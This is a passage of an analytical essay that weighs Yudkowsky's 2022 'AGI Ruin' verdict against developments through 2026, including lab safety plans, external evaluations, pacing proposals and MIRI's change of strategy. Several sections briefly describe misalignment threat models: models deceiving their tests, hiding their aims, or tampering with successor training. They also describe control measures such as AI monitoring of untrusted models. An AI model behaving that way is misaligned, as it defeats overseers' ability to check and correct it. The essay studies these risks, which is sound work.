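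Cappelen and colleagues also consider survival by sheer luck, in which powerful AI systems keep trying to destroy humanity and each attempt happens to fail. They dismiss it because people would have to be lucky "again and again". This objection applies less to Karnofsky's scenario, which relies mainly on human-level AI being easy to align. That would be true for everyone who builds such a system, although people would still have to cope with stronger systems later.

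The verdict depends on humanity's chance of survival, which one can estimate from the four routes. In one of the philosophers' illustrative cases, a technical plateau has a 10% chance of saving humanity. If it fails, a ban has a 20% chance. If that also fails, alignment has a 50% chance, and if alignment fails, oversight has a 40% chance. Multiplying the chances of failure gives a 21.6% risk of destruction, which leaves a 78.4% chance of survival. Alignment accounts for 36 of those percentage points, a ban for 18, oversight for about 14 and the plateau for 10.

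Suppose, adding two assumptions that are not theirs, that 90% of the dying worlds had no plan and that the only survivors without one are those saved by a technical plateau. Then about 13% of surviving worlds lack a plan, close to the pessimistic figure in the first example, and learning that our world has none cuts its chance of survival from 78% to 34%. But if half of the worlds saved by a ban or by alignment also had no plan, 47% of survivors lack one, and the chance falls only to 66%.

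The philosophers' figures need adjusting before they can be compared with Yudkowsky's, because they cover a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. Yudkowsky's standard for survival is easier to meet, but he thinks a world without preparation would almost never stumble into a lasting ban or a harmless AI. Christiano and Karnofsky think it might do so fairly often.

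## What the record since 2022 shows

Yudkowsky gave his verdict less than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December 2026, AI companies had published safety plans, outside evaluators had spent weeks inside one of them, and the heads of two AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry. It is too late for humanity to start early, but the other five signs could all have changed.

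### Written plans

In 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team rejected the claim that surviving worlds would probably already have a plan. Less than three years later, Google DeepMind published one, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It explains how the company intends to prevent severe harm to humanity from people misusing AGI or from AGI knowingly acting against its developers' intentions.

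They propose two lines of defence against misaligned systems. During training, AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. For instance, two copies of a model might show a human judge flaws in each other's answers. If the trained system turns out to be misaligned anyway, the company would treat it like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and having other AI systems monitor it.

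Shah and colleagues accept part of Yudkowsky's premise. They say developers cannot wait for harms on this scale to happen before responding, and they cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out a nuclear weapon igniting the atmosphere. But they also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI will not make large sudden jumps in ability while computing power and research effort grow gradually. On that assumption, the company can test its methods on each generation of systems and prepare only for the next few. They call the result "a roadmap rather than a solution". It leaves novel risks from superintelligence to future work and doesn't cover governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical side.

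A critic of the verdict can point out that a leading developer now has a public plan with stated assumptions. A defender can reply that the plan postpones the problem Yudkowsky considers lethal. The reply has some force, because gradual progress could still lead to a system able to kill everyone. That system would resemble its predecessor, so methods tested on the predecessor would be more likely to work, but they could still fail.

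In July 2026, *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, introduced the AI Futures Project's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In the scenario, a series of alarming AI developments convinces the US government that the situation is getting out of control, and governments agree to slow AI down. One reader called this a wish-list because the United States makes only good decisions, and asked who could put such a deal together within three or four years. Another worried that whoever sets the permitted pace could use that power to create artificial scarcity and profit from it.

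The first objection doesn't make the scenario useless, because any treaty plan has to assume that some governments decide well. But it does show how far the scenario is from what point 42 describes, since a small group wrote the plan and humanity has not yet adopted it.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI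 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

Both proposals depend on governments or competitors agreeing to them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supported several of Amodei's ideas, including his view that a federal law should leave states free to go further. But he complained that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

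Outside graders have reached a similar judgement. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. In existential safety, the category closest to Yudkowsky's concern, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The institute says companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached danger thresholds.

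Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that several of the reviewers were already prominent in warning about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against the risk, so the reviewers were not a cross-section of opinion. Mistral, which came last, objected that the grading penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the November proposals. But anyone can check the change in the pause pledges by comparing old documents with new ones, and that change means some of the plans have become weaker since companies first wrote them.

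Yudkowsky's complaint that most organisations have no plan is therefore out of date for the leading companies. His other complaint, that he could immediately see the holes in every candidate plan, holds up better. Shah and colleagues list many of the holes in their own plan, and other critics now point out the rest.

### Self-criticism inside the companies

The people in Yudkowsky's surviving worlds look for flaws in their own plans. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by letting outsiders investigate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews with employees, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that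 Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, whether its findings depended on them, and its main conclusions about risk.

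Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more reassuring, saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

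A critic of the verdict would say that Anthropic invited scrutiny and allowed an uncomfortable result to appear, while a defender would say that its leaders should have told the public about their doubts themselves. The redactions are harder to fault, at least by Yudkowsky's standards, since he thinks an adequate AGI project would keep its research results private. But such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether self-criticism is thorough or merely polite.

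Two departures, though a small sample, suggest that some employees did not think internal criticism was enough. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

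### Talent and the time left

Since 2022, far fewer people seem to have moved into alignment than the half of would-be string theorists Yudkowsky had in mind. Thirty people did sign Google DeepMind's plan, and Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of its responsible practices. But Anthropic's recruits are hard to count as talent moving into alignment, because the company also builds some of the most capable AI. At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

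The string theory comparison also leaves out AI systems that do research, which hardly existed in 2022. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, so AI systems already do a good deal of research on AI. If they contributed as much to alignment, the shortage of physicists would matter less.

LessWrong readers argued about this in 2026. One said that models are much better at software engineering than at conceptual research, because companies train them on tasks that are profitable and easy to check. If so, AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Another replied that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so automated researchers can make more attempts for the same money. The first reader answered that these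 results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The two disagreed mainly about what counts as progress, the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in point 38.

Acceleration also makes the late start a bigger problem. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the past year. Some alignment work takes a fixed number of years, for instance because people have to train and institutions have to form, and faster progress means that AI systems change more in that time.

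### Warnings and the answers to them

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, gives a more serious answer than the shrugs and calls to wait that Yudkowsky described in 2022. Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof and wrongly assume that AI systems pursue a single narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they train on. Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk, because some of the strange behaviour that emerges could be persistent and destructive.

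This is the kind of reason that point 43 asks for, although Amodei also wanted to keep rules limited until there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he had changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Critics of the verdict can cite this as a case where evidence short of a catastrophe persuaded somebody with power, but its defenders can point out that two months later he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable and wanted to keep building.

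One reader who doubted that AI would become superintelligent soon said he would support international restrictions if AI raised annual economic growth above 10% or pushed unemployment above 20%. He deserves credit for naming thresholds in advance. But if Yudkowsky is right, a dangerous system could arrive before AI has either effect.

The warnings no longer depend on Yudkowsky alone. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference that month that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines coexist, Axios reported. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

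Most of these people warn about the danger in general, while Yudkowsky meant the work of identifying specific lethal problems. But others do that work too. One LessWrong commenter thought that researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes now perform better than MIRI in detailed technical debates. This sign has changed the most clearly since 2022.

Governments have begun to respond too. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it, and had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the US Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks from AI, including loss of control over models, at its first meeting in October. They also report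 that political groups that favour AI safety became major election funders, while a rival group that had launched with over $100 million reported no new donations for a quarter. The US set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After talks between the two countries in November, President Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

Some of the opposition concerned motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company would shape the rules to suit itself. Dave Karpf had raised a related worry in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that an unrestrained race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. These objections may be good reasons to have somebody else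 write the rules, but they don't show that the warning is wrong, because a danger can be real even if the person describing it stands to profit.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders already doubted their past research, and during 2023 they became less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. But the public and policymakers responded to MIRI's warnings more reasonably than it had expected. Its new chief executive wrote that the situation still looked bleak, though "a little less bleak" than a year before.

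MIRI's aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It argued that governments unwilling to go that far should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also thought people should stop attempting alignment at their present level of ability. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. They put their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

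MIRI has its own public plan, which it considered very unlikely to work but better than the others it knew. A halt that covered everybody would answer Yudkowsky's earlier objection that a few cooperating projects could not stop the rest. One MIRI member disagreed with the new priorities and added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research remained the institute's advantage and that solid technical arguments would persuade government scientists and company leaders better than philosophical ones. An outside reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

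### Rereading the list in 2026

In April 2026, a LessWrong contributor from outside the field compared *AGI Ruin* with four years of progress. The contributor agreed with most of the list but passed quickly over points 37 to 43, lacking the experience to dispute them. The reassessment is therefore relevant to the verdict only where it addresses the technical premises behind it.

On those points, the contributor thought Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and the first big gains in science and engineering to come from people working with such systems. Yudkowsky had warned about "powerful" systems and conditions "far out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in training, without saying how powerful or how far. The contributor argued that a method only has to keep working from one model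 to the next, not all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4, and that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky feared had not come, even though AI was already doing much of the work of AI research.

The contributor also used the 2025 book against point 4, which says that the leading developers would only delay the danger by holding back. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, now believe that governments could stop AI development. A commenter replied, correctly, that point 4 had always made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. But that exception has grown from a remote possibility into MIRI's main hope.

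Other commenters questioned how reassuring the small steps were. They argued that danger might stay near zero through several models and then rise steeply, even if ability grew at a constant rate. One model might seem harmless, the next might seem probably safe, and a slightly better one might pass its tests by deception and then tamper with the training of its successors. Another commenter said that Anthropic's plan was to apply every method it had and hope that this would be enough. This commenter had not read the company's reports but thought it very possible that they gave less assurance about alignment over time, because the company's tests relied partly on models being unable to hide their aims.

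Christiano's record is also imperfect. One commenter recalled that he had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also reported that Christiano now put only a 40% chance on a slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

Yudkowsky usually argues in his defence that a person can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The contributor answered that some of Yudkowsky's critics had predicted the course of AI development rather well and expected a different outcome. Their success is a reason to take their views on the outcome more seriously. But the predictions that have come true so far are about systems that people could still correct when something went wrong, and Yudkowsky's premise is about the first system that they cannot correct.
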